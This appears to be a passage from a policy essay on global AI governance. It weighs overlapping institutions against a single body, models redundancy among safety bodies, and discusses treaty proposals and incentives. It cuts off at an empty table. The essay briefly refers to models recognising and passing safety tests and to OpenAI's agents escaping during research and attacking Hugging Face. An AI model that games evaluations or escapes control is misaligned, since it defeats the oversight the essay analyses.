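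The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a related case for polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision at different levels make their own rules while taking account of one another. On this view, cities and provinces need not wait for a treaty, and people learn more from many attempts than from one. By 2010 California and a group of north-eastern US states had each adopted limits on emissions. Keohane and Victor doubted that the north-eastern scheme would change anybody's behaviour, because its permits sold so cheaply, but they expected the Californian scheme to be stronger. A single national scheme would not have allowed that comparison. *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change* proposes that international bodies support such efforts directly, through incentives and advice, to bypass national governments that refuse to act.

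States can usefully experiment with different rules for hiring software. One could require a yearly bias audit and another could require only that employers keep records, and after a few years researchers could compare who got the jobs. Some applicants would suffer under the worse rule, but the state could change it. This method is much less attractive for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. If a lenient state allowed the model's release and someone used it to cause an outbreak, people in stricter states might die too.

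Even for the climate, Keohane and Victor endorsed a regime complex only in relative terms. In slides for a London lecture, also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better and that governments should "make the best of a bad situation". He and Victor set six standards for a good regime complex: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, rules that fit the available knowledge). They acknowledged that the climate institutions did not meet these standards. When they published the argument in 2011, they saw little reason to expect the emerging arrangements to cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to two degrees.

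### Three watchers and a blind spot

Another argument for overlap is that one institution can back up another. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article with the story of a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. An airliner has a lot of redundancy, meaning spare parts and alternative ways of doing the same job, and Landau thought government agencies should have more of it too.

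He also thought organisations find their mistakes through duplication. In an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, "error could not be detected". Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post that quotes the passage, applies it to the F-35 fighter. Once the Pentagon had committed to a single aircraft for decades, it had no alternative to judge the results against. If the world had only one AI testing body and its tests were poor, there would likewise be no other tests to compare them with.

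In theory, redundancy can greatly reduce the risk of failure. Farnam Street quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in which a car has several brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. If the circuits fail independently, two will fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

Suppose that an AI governance body misses 20% of the serious dangers it should warn about. Three such bodies, working independently, would all miss the same danger 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

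Now suppose the bodies share a blind spot, perhaps because all three rely on tests that a model can recognise and behave well in. They all miss the same 10% of dangers, though each still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss one in nine of the remaining dangers, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, which is more than twelve times as high as before.

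| Number of bodies | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the blind spot | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 18.5% |

With the blind spot, a second body is well worth having, but a fourth is nearly useless. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, Jones (2025) explains that no number of spare parts can push the risk of total failure below the risk of a failure they all share. Jones says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, far less than the half in this example. But even if only a tenth of each body's misses came from a shared cause, all three would miss about 2.6% of dangers, roughly three times the rate if their misses were independent.

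Jones recommends parts that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers and do not share a power supply or a location. By that standard, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel are a fairly weak backup for each other. They share a chair, Bengio, and both depend heavily on published research and developers' disclosures. Having separate backers probably protects them better against political pressure than against a mistake in the underlying science. An institution that collected reports from the victims of AI incidents might add more than a third panel of scientists would. In July 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, told OpenAI that its agents had escaped.

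The last column of the table assumes that each body raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no danger, independently of the others. With three bodies, at least one false alarm occurs 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's work to cover both failing to act on a real danger and acting on a false one. An organisation can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If governments acted only when two of the three independent bodies agreed, false alarms would fall to about 0.7%, but governments would miss 10.4% of real dangers instead of 0.8%.

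The right rule for acting on a warning depends on the harm. For a model that might spread a pathogen, it seems reasonable to pause a release on one credible warning, since a needless delay does far less harm than an epidemic. For a hiring tool that thousands of employers use, a regulator might want a second opinion before ordering them all to stop. Somebody has to choose the rule in advance. Otherwise, when institutions disagree about a model, a government can justify either stopping or releasing it by citing whichever institution supports that choice.

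### How institutions learn to give way

The plant gene dispute lasted so long partly because no institution had to accept another's rules. But institutions sometimes do so voluntarily, which political scientists call deference. In 2005, for example, the UN Security Council urged states to follow the rules on terrorist financing written by the Financial Action Task Force, a smaller specialist body. The Council could have written its own, but it would have needed the same expertise and might have contradicted rules that banks already followed.

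Pratt, in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), studied how often international organisations defer to one another, using more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that deal with counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He scored how one organisation referred to another on a scale from 1 to 5. A passing mention on an unrelated matter scored 1, an attempt to coordinate scored 3, and explicit acceptance of the other's authority scored 5. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation scored 5 in 2002, when it said that its members were carrying out the Security Council's counterterrorism resolutions. Pratt counted 740 cases of deference among 16 counterterrorism organisations, 426 among ten intellectual property organisations and 110 among six election monitoring organisations.

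Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to write rules on different parts of the subject. Deference may have led them to divide the work, or they may have deferred because they already did different work and had little to disagree about.

Pratt also tested what made deference more likely. In all three statistical models in Pratt's corrected results, organisations with weaker member states tended to defer to those with more powerful members. Efficiency also mattered, though less consistently. In two of the three models, deference was more common between an organisation that could make binding rules and one with technical expertise, and organisations deferred more to those that could take decisions easily. So overlapping institutions can work out which defers to which without a central authority, but powerful states may get more say in the outcome. This may be a problem for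 AI governance, because the G7 includes the United States and WAICO includes China, so neither group has an obvious reason to defer to the other.

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude explain how rivalry between institutions can lead to a division of labour. When two institutions regulate the same thing, they compete for the attention of governments, many of which belong to both. Those governments gain little from rules that permanently contradict each other, so they push each institution towards the part it does best. In one of Gehring and Faude's examples, the World Trade Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization all had some claim to regulate trade in genetically modified crops, and they settled into separate tasks after a period of conflict.

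Secretariats do much of the practical work of coordination. In 1998, WTO members asked their secretariat to contact the FAO, the biodiversity convention and UPOV, three of the rival institutions in the plant gene dispute, for information about their activities. Without simple contacts like these, institutions can easily duplicate each other's work. *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (Pratt, 2015) describes two Asian regional bodies that separately ran workshops on preventing cyberterrorism in 2011 and early 2012.

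Pratt found that organisations were more likely to coordinate their rules if they shared many members, if they had well-developed permanent structures, and if the field contained one large, central organisation for the others to follow. Shared members also made a division of labour more likely, but well-developed structures made it less likely, because established organisations were less willing or able to change what they did. This is a reason to settle the roles of AI institutions while they are young. WAICO is still being set up, so staying out of frontier safety testing now would probably be easier than giving it up in ten years.

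### Ranking and specialisation

Political scientists have since sorted regime complexes by hierarchy and by differentiation, which is the degree to which institutions do different jobs or serve different regions. The two can vary separately, which gives four basic types:

| | Different jobs | Similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear hierarchy** | Financial regulation: consistent rules and little forum shopping | Peacekeeping: some rivalry, which the UN restrains |
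| **Little or no hierarchy** | Climate: few substitutes, but nobody to settle conflicts | Plant genes: contradictory rules and the most forum shopping |

In financial regulation, more than 20 bodies write standards for banking, securities, accounting and other areas, with the Financial Stability Board above them. A bank that dislikes the rules on its reserves gains nothing by going to the accounting body, which doesn't make those rules. Peacekeeping has more duplication, since both the UN and thirteen regional organisations do it. But the regional organisations rely on the UN for resources and mostly prefer to act with its legal approval, so the overlap tends to help.

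When Geith and colleagues mapped AI governance, its institutions had little hierarchy and only a weak division of labour, the worst of the four positions. Under the classification, institutions in that position compete and should eventually specialise or fall under the influence of the strongest, which gives some hope. But some fields have moved the other way. Nuclear arms control had a central treaty and a fairly clear division of labour before the 1970s, and lost much of both as technology changed and the Cold War ended. Education governance centred on UNESCO until rich countries shifted money to the World Bank and the OECD.

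Scholars applied the scheme to eight regime complexes and found that it mostly predicted how far states changed their policies. The main exception was the euro crisis, where creditor states made the lending institutions work together and debtor governments adjusted more than predicted as a result. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that determined governments can get good results from a badly arranged set of institutions. But the scheme needs harder tests, since these were case studies in a collection that its inventors organised.

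### Do more institutions change what states do?

It is hard to tell whether a regime complex works better than a single institution. Nobody can observe the same subject under both arrangements at once, and the reasons governments create a new institution can also affect the results. If states set up a second AI body because the first was failing, for example, poor results afterwards would not show that the second one did harm. Scholars have also measured different things, such as legitimacy, flexibility or contradictions between rules, so two of them can reach opposite conclusions about overlap without disagreeing.

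Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, chose a single measure, which was how far international institutions cause governments to change their policies. In his model, each institution sets a standard and rewards any country that meets it. A country below the standard will raise its own policy if:

value of the reward ≥ required standard − current standard

Suppose 100 countries have rules for testing AI, spread evenly on a strictness scale from 0 (no tests) to 100 (very strict tests). One international body certifies any country that reaches 60, and each country is willing to raise its score by up to 30 points to be certified. Countries between 30 and 60 will therefore tighten their rules. Those above 60 already qualify, and those below 30 would have to raise their scores by more than they are willing to, so about 30 countries change their rules.

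Then a second body opens and offers an equally valuable certificate to any country that reaches 20. Countries between 20 and 60 no longer have to do anything. Only the 20 countries below that level raise their standards, and by less on average, which is the race to the bottom that critics of overlap fear.

Suppose instead that the second body demands 90 and offers a certificate worth 50, because foreign customers trust it more. The same 30 countries still climb to 60, and about 20 more, those between 70 and 90, climb to 90 for the better certificate. About 50 countries improve their rules, so two bodies do better than one. The result depends on whether a stricter institution can offer something that a laxer one can't.

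Pratt then looked for the same pattern in real institutions. He compared countries that gained access to a new institution with similar countries that did not, before and after the change. He used election monitors as an example of institutions that offer different rewards, since a strict monitor's approval is a stronger signal that the vote was fair. He used development banks as an example of institutions that offer the same reward, since a $20 million loan pays for the same project whichever bank it comes from.

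Gaining a new election monitor was associated with an improvement of about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale of how openly and competitively countries choose their leaders. Gaining a new development bank made no clear difference to economic regulation. Both results fit the theory, but the second is a weak test of it because Pratt had predicted that extra banks would either do harm or have no effect.

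The election result has problems too. Pratt limited the comparison to weaker states, which could not easily create new monitors themselves, and matched countries by their recent history, but a new monitor might still arrive in a region because democracy was already spreading there. The effect was also small, and the study compared countries with more institutions to countries with fewer, not a regime complex to a single worldwide body. In a follow-up, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes*, Pratt (2023) kept the election case but replaced the banks with schemes that certify forest carbon offsets, and reached the same general conclusion.

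Other research on elections is less encouraging. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Verdicts*, found that when monitors disagree, people become less certain whether anyone cheated and whether the monitors themselves are reliable. Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, try to explain why low-quality monitoring has increased as the field has grown more complicated. If voters and foreign governments can't tell a serious monitor from a lenient one, the serious monitor's approval is worth no more than the lenient one's, and the race to the bottom can begin after all.

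The same would be true of AI testers. A strict certificate for a frontier model might be worth having if banks and hospitals demanded it before buying, or if insurers charged less for models that had it. Otherwise a company could get a cheaper certificate from a less strict tester and advertise that instead. A similar incentive is harder to find for near-term harms such as biased hiring. Rejected applicants don't choose the employer's software, and an employer may care more about its price than about which tester approved it.

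### The case for a regime complex in AI

Several writers have argued for a regime complex in AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose Carnegie Endowment paper predicted one, give three reasons to want it. First, AI governance has to make progress in several areas at once, including scientific understanding, wider access and military uses, and different institutions can specialise. Second, membership can vary with the task, so a development programme can be open to everybody while a few capable states test dangerous models. Third, governments can begin with voluntary principles when a treaty would take too long.

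Other writers reach similar conclusions. In 2024 Huw Roberts and colleagues argued for strengthening existing institutions and the links between them, because competition among states made a new central body unlikely to succeed. The network Brookings proposed also has the advantage that it could start from work governments are already doing. In his 2025 book, Matthijs Maas adds that AI may change the institutions themselves, for instance by giving them better tools to check whether states comply with a treaty.

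These arguments are strongest where the tasks are separate. Training officials in Kenya and testing a model for knowledge of pathogens need different people and money, and either can proceed without the other. They are weaker in an emergency, when three institutions with different members may each wait for the others to act. Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex can leave gaps and waste effort because nobody directs it, and that it gives dissatisfied states more room to choose whichever institution suits them or set up rivals. They want governments to agree on shared principles from the start, and they praise Britain for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. They also treat cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has badly fragmented its governance.

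Climate policy is one of the more hopeful comparisons for advocates of an AI regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, but such an arrangement has not solved climate change, and global emissions are much higher than they were in 1992. That does not prove that a single institution would have done better. The Kyoto Protocol came closest to a comprehensive regime, and it failed largely because the states that mattered most had no obligations under it. A regime complex may simply be what remains after governments fail to agree.

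The comparison with climate policy is also difficult because restraint over dangerous models may not add up as emissions cuts do. Every tonne of carbon that a country avoids emitting helps a little, even if its neighbours do nothing, and scattered efforts against biased hiring add up in the same way. But if nine developers keep a model that can design pathogens secure and a tenth publishes one, the tenth has undone much of what the other nine achieved. Overlapping institutions that together cover 90% of developers might therefore deal with most of the bias and relatively little of the catastrophic risk.

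### Conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon and colleagues suggested three tests for whether AI institutions are organising themselves well enough to do without a central one: whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps in governance without being told to.

AI governance institutions had fairly little conflict with one another in 2026. But this is weak evidence that they fit together well, since most of their texts are voluntary and WAICO has no rules yet that could conflict with another institution's.

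Institutions coordinated better than the mapping of 2015 to 2024 might suggest. The G20 uses the OECD's principles, which is a simple form of deference, the OECD also does administrative work for the G7, and the safety report has accommodated the UN panel. But most of these links are between institutions that the same rich democracies lead or fund. WAICO shares no members with the G7 and has no comparable tie to it, which is roughly what Pratt's finding about shared membership would predict.

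The institutions have done worst at filling gaps, at least for catastrophic risk. The UN Dialogue and WAICO have brought in countries that the earlier initiatives left out, and national agencies can use older laws against many near-term harms. But six years after Cihon and colleagues noted the gap in governing AI-enabled cyberwarfare, no international body can order a developer to stop an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign hospital instead of Hugging Face, the hospital's government could not have called an international emergency service, because none exists.

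## Would the leading AI powers join one body for every kind of risk?

An emergency service for AI could do little without the United States and China, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Chesterman points out that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the main chokepoints of frontier AI, such as computing power and cloud services. Without the two countries, a world body could still advise other governments on hiring software, but it could not make a Californian company shut down a runaway agent.

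### Many members or strict rules

Political scientists call the conflict between participation and strictness a choice between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules).

The Paris Agreement of 2015 was designed for broad membership. Each government must set an emissions target, but it chooses the target itself and faces no penalty for missing it. It reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Nearly every country joined, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto. But the pledges add up to less than the agreement's temperature goals require. Even with these easy terms, the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

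A broad, weak agreement can grow stronger. Chesterman observes that governments deliberately built human rights law this way, seeking wide participation before deep obligations. But it took 28 years to get from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, to binding law, when the two main treaties based on it took effect in 1976.

The Paris method might work fairly well for near-term harms, which concern nearly every state. Most countries have employers who use hiring software and teenagers who talk to chatbots. Each government could set its own rules, report on them and copy what worked elsewhere. A country with weak rules would mostly hurt its own residents.

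An agreement on frontier AI needs fewer members at first but much more demanding commitments, because letting a government choose its own target does little good if its developers are the careless ones. The membership would soon have to grow, because as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model takes less computing power and more countries can build one. A treaty among five states might need twenty a few years later, and the new members would have had no part in writing it.

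A body for both kinds of risk would struggle to apply one set of terms to everything. Paris-style terms would make even its rules on models that can design pathogens voluntary. But if it required strict inspections for everything, many governments would stay out because of the rules on hiring software, which they might have accepted in a milder form.

### What Washington and Beijing accept

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They planned the next round for November. The White House's account, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), matches the Chinese one almost word for word, except that it calls AI "super intelligence",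 Donald Trump's preferred term.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

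The United States is still unlikely to join a world regulator. At that week's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, which would presumably include a new UN agency. After the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a longer version of the Bessent story on ChinaTechNews.

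China is much more willing to join international bodies and founded one, WAICO, but WAICO focuses mainly on development. IANS reports that at the APEC summit Xi called for wider use of AI and easier movement of data across borders, and promised $20 million for APEC cooperation. Even if the Chinese government supports a broad AI organisation, it may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

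The two powers have therefore started by addressing severe risks bilaterally, with few obligations. They deal with at least one common near-term harm separately. In Shenzhen, Xi mentioned online fraud alongside drugs and illegal immigration, rather than in his remarks on AI.

A disaster might make the leading AI powers more willing to join. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), like Chesterman, suggests that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small crisis, and the incident channel followed two months later. The attack may have helped bring the channel about, but the channel is only a way to exchange warnings and carries no power to stop anything.

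### When states merge two subjects

In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) ask when governments prefer to combine two regimes. They assume that states often disagree about how important cooperation on each issue is. The answer then depends on spillover, which is the effect that cooperation on one issue has on the other. Spillover is positive if progress on one issue helps with the other, and negative if it hinders it.

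Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative spillovers encourage governments to merge regimes, whereas the conventional view was that positive ones do too. This makes sense because a country can often enjoy a positive spillover without a merger. If research on controlling frontier models also makes chatbots safer for teenagers, a government that cares only about teenagers benefits anyway, so it has little reason to give the frontier safety body a vote on its chatbot rules. That government would want a say in the safety body's rules if they made chatbots worse for teenagers.

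The theory weakens an argument that supporters of an integrated AI body often make, which is that both missions can use the same tests. Such tests are a positive spillover, so they may give two agencies a good reason to share a laboratory without persuading any government to merge them. A conflict, such as the one between privacy rules and cyberattack investigations, would be more persuasive.

Johnson and Urpelainen tested their argument on environmental regimes, but that field also suggests a limit to it, since governments can often find an easier remedy than a merger. Governments amended the ozone treaty to deal with the HFC conflict, and they did not create a World Environment Organization in response to the conflict over forests.

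An invented example shows how the theory might apply to AI. Norland builds frontier models, and Southland is a poorer country that uses them. They are discussing two issues:

- *Limits on releasing model weights.* Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy and try to strip out its safeguards. Limits would reduce misuse. But Southland's hospitals and small companies rely on free weights, so limits would also reduce its access to AI.
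- *An access programme.* Norland would pay for Southland to use supervised models over the internet and would train its engineers.

Suppose the limits work only if both countries enforce them, because criminals could otherwise run copies from Southland. The limits are worth 6 points to Norland. Southland gains 2 points from reduced misuse but loses 5 from reduced access. The programme leaves Norland 2 points worse off and Southland 5 points better off. Each country accepts any deal that doesn't leave it worse off.

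| Agreement | Norland | Southland | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits alone | +6 | 2 − 5 = −3 | Southland refuses |
| Programme alone | −2 | +5 | Norland refuses |
| Both together | 6 − 2 = +4 | 2 − 5 + 5 = +2 | Both accept |

Separate talks produce nothing, while a joint bargain leaves both countries better off. Now change only the spillover, meaning the effect of the limits on Southland's access:

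| Effect of limits on Southland's access | Southland's result from limits alone | Separate talks produce | Norland's view of a joint bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +4 | Limits | Worse: 4 points instead of 6 |
| 0 | +2 | Limits | Worse: 4 points instead of 6 |
| −5 | −3 | Nothing | Better: 4 points instead of 0 |
| −8 | −6 | Nothing | Impossible on these terms, as Southland would get −1 |

When the spillover is positive or zero, Southland accepts the limits for their own sake. Norland then has no reason to pay for the programme. A joint bargain is needed, and possible, when:

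gain from reduced misuse < loss of access ≤ gain from reduced misuse + value of the programme

With these numbers, Southland's loss of access must be more than 2 points and at most 7. Norland's gain from the limits must also cover the cost of the programme.

Even then, the two countries may not need a joint institution. They could sign two treaties on the same day and make each conditional on the other. A single body would be more useful later, when somebody had to decide whether Norland had delivered the training it promised.

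The example also gives Southland more power than many poor countries have. If Norland could secure its weights on its own, it could impose the limits, get its 6 points and leave Southland with −3. American chip export controls already work roughly this way, since they don't require the consent of the countries that lose access.

Adding a rule on biased hiring would help the leading AI powers reach a bargain only if one of them wanted the rule enough to give something up for it.

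### Trading one issue for another

Diplomats call this kind of bargain issue linkage. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The TRIPS agreement on patents was another such bargain. In AI, developing countries might agree to secure dangerous models and report incidents if richer states gave them computing time, trained their engineers and helped build models in their languages.

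But either side can use one issue as leverage on the other. Once the joint deal is in place, Southland could threaten to stop enforcing the limits unless Norland pays more. Norland gains 4 points overall, so it would be better off paying almost 4 more than losing the deal. Norland could also cut the programme until it was worth just over 3 points to Southland, which would still do slightly better by staying.

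Such threats are much more dangerous when one of the issues is a catastrophic risk. If two governments quarrelled over a training budget and one stopped enforcing limits on models that can design pathogens, people in countries with no part in the quarrel could die. Linkage can also discourage governments from breaking the safety rules, because those that did would lose the training and computing time too. That works best when members seldom disagree about anything else, but an integrated body would give them more to disagree about because it would also handle jobs, fraud, privacy and hiring.

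The United States and China have so far been able to discuss one AI issue while quarrelling over another. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi still called for closer coordination on AI's security risks. If a single agreement had covered both chips and incidents, China might have suspended the incident channel in protest over the chip limits.

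### A treaty about catastrophe alone

Some proposals avoid these trades by leaving near-term harms out. The IAEA is the usual model, since its inspectors check nuclear material in countries that agree on little else. The legal scholar Judit Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, considers the comparison only partly valid, because AI development is decentralised and moves quickly. The theft of a model's weights is also harder for an inspector to notice than the theft of uranium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

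Bayer proposes an International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO), led at first by the EU, solely to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation, which she considers important but too divisive for a global agreement. States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would take part. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours.

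Bayer proposes enforcement through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model that stays on its developer's computers. IAIGO would license the APIs of high-risk models and could revoke licences or access keys. She also suggests a special internet domain, .aiapi, so that customers could recognise licensed services. Governments could veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement.

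This could work against a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it would do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download, or one that an army or a developer runs on its own machines. OpenAI's agents escaped during research, so a licence for its public API might not have stopped them. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered APIs and closed systems are ways around the scheme.

It may also be hard to keep the mandate narrow. Bayer notes that leading companies' contracts already forbid some military uses, surveillance and disinformation, and wants IAIGO to extend that approach. But governments disagree about surveillance almost as much as about privacy. It is not obvious why the United States and China would accept European leadership, even if Bayer is right that many countries trust the EU more than either of them.

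*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, instead recommends a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because development could otherwise continue.

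Supporters of a computing threshold point out that chips are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. But they disagree about where to set it. Among the proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10^21 computing operations, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. The highest of these is ten thousand times the lowest. Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10^25. The threshold in California's SB 53 is four times the level at which Bilge's ban would start.

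A body with the power to pause development would also need a test that governments trust. Britain's AI safety institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well might still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would therefore make developers prove that a model is safe. A government whose leading company faced a costly pause might prefer to make the institutes prove that the model is dangerous. The existing network of institutes has no such powers, and China was not a founding member.

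Even this treaty does not separate the two kinds of risk completely. Scholefield and colleagues leave out jobs, inequality and the environment because the proposals they reviewed do not directly apply to those issues. But they count bias among the ways an AI system can malfunction, so an auditor of a frontier model might still check for it.

The main objection to a narrow agreement is that it asks most of the world to follow rules it had little say in. A country worried about jobs and fraud might see a catastrophe treaty as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, especially if the treaty also took away free models. Bayer recognises this danger and proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal and public comment to keep IAIGO from becoming "a cartel of early adopters". She also suggests the organisation could later add branches for ethics and human rights.

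Countries left out at the start may doubt that later branches will come. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have nuclear weapons. Yet a broad treaty that the leading AI powers refused to join would not protect those countries from catastrophe either. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for including everyone may be that a regime has to be global to work, because people who want to misuse AI can move or hide their location. That is a reason to include every country, but it doesn't show that one body should handle every kind of risk.

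### Who has the power to make it work?

Chesterman's more basic objection to debates about institutional design is that talk of what "we" should do about AI hides the differences between governments, international institutions and companies. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" in Maas's book on AI governance. People can explain why humanity needs a treaty without explaining why anyone powerful enough to create one would want to.

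The invented bargain has this weakness too, because it treats Norland as one player. In practice, a company would decide whether to release the weights. If it expected free weights to win customers, it could lose money under limits that benefited the country as a whole, and it might lobby against them. Norland's government would then have to be willing to overrule one of the country's most valuable companies before it could promise Southland such limits.

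Governments have the means to restrict access to advanced AI. Besides chip controls, Chesterman points to a January 2025 US rule that restricted exports of certain advanced models' weights. But the next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026 that administration had arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the benchmarking process was classified.

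Chesterman observes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, states with more capacity to use such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If the same is true of frontier AI, the easiest members to recruit will be the states with the least to give up. That matters less for near-term harms than for catastrophic risk, where an international inspector would need access to a few American and Chinese laboratories. Even the United States government has been examining new models only with the companies' consent.

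## Inside one body, would one kind of risk crowd out the other?

The director of an integrated body would have to divide staff, money and attention between near-term harms and catastrophic risk every year. Crowding out happens when one mission loses these resources to the other. People who worry about this disagree over which mission would lose. Some expect talk of extinction to take resources from work on discrimination, while others expect many complaints about chatbots to tie up the engineers who should be testing frontier models.

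### Effort follows rewards

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. The scores measure basic skills fairly well but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to neglect those. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

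In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only an imperfect measure of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on that measure. Errors in the measure make the worker's pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. If the tasks don't affect one another, the best commission on each is:

α = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

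Here B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the error in the measure. If B′, r and C″ are all 1, the commission with a perfect measure is 1, so the worker keeps the full value of any extra effort. With an error of 1 the commission falls to a half, and with an error of 4 it falls to a fifth.

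The answer changes when the tasks compete for the worker's time. Suppose the employer needs both tasks done but can't measure the second at all. Any commission on the first would draw the worker's whole effort there, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the first task can be measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder could earn the bonus by taking less care. The fixed wage works in their model because people will do some work without a bonus.

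An AI agency could count some results of its work on near-term harms, such as complaints closed and money refunded. Its work on catastrophic risk would ideally produce nothing visible, and a year without a disaster might mean that the agency had done well or been lucky. A legislature that judged the agency by its numbers would therefore encourage it to neglect catastrophic risk, much as a school that pays teachers for test scores encourages them to neglect what the tests don't measure.

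Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer dividing many tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. But sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure wouldn't separate near-term harms from catastrophic risk. Late incident reports from frontier developers are as easy to count as refunds, while hidden bias in hiring software is much harder to count. An agency that chased countable results might therefore neglect Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday as well as preparations for a runaway agent.

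By design, the model omits any benefit from having one person do related tasks, so it can't show whether to split a team that tests one AI system for both kinds of harm.

### Dividing a hundred staff

An invented agency shows how much damage a biased reward could do. It has 100 staff, with N of them working on near-term harms and C on catastrophic risk. Each mission has diminishing returns, so going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 40 to 80. Society values the missions equally:

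value to society = ln N + ln C

The best split is 50 and 50. But suppose the director gets four times as much credit for visible harms, in headlines and at budget hearings. The director will then maximise:

credit to the director = 4 ln N + ln C

This is highest when 4/N = 1/C, so N is four times C and the split is 80 and 20. Another person would then do four times as much good on catastrophic risk as on near-term harms, but the director has no reason to move anybody.

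The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of their product, so society's result depends only on N × C. The biased agency of 100 people gets 80 × 20 = 1,600. An evenly split agency of 80 people would get the same from 40 × 40, so the bias in effect wastes 20 salaries.

| Director's credit for near-term harms compared with catastrophic risk | Near-term staff | Catastrophic-risk staff | Size of an evenly split agency that would do as well |
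|---|---|---|---|
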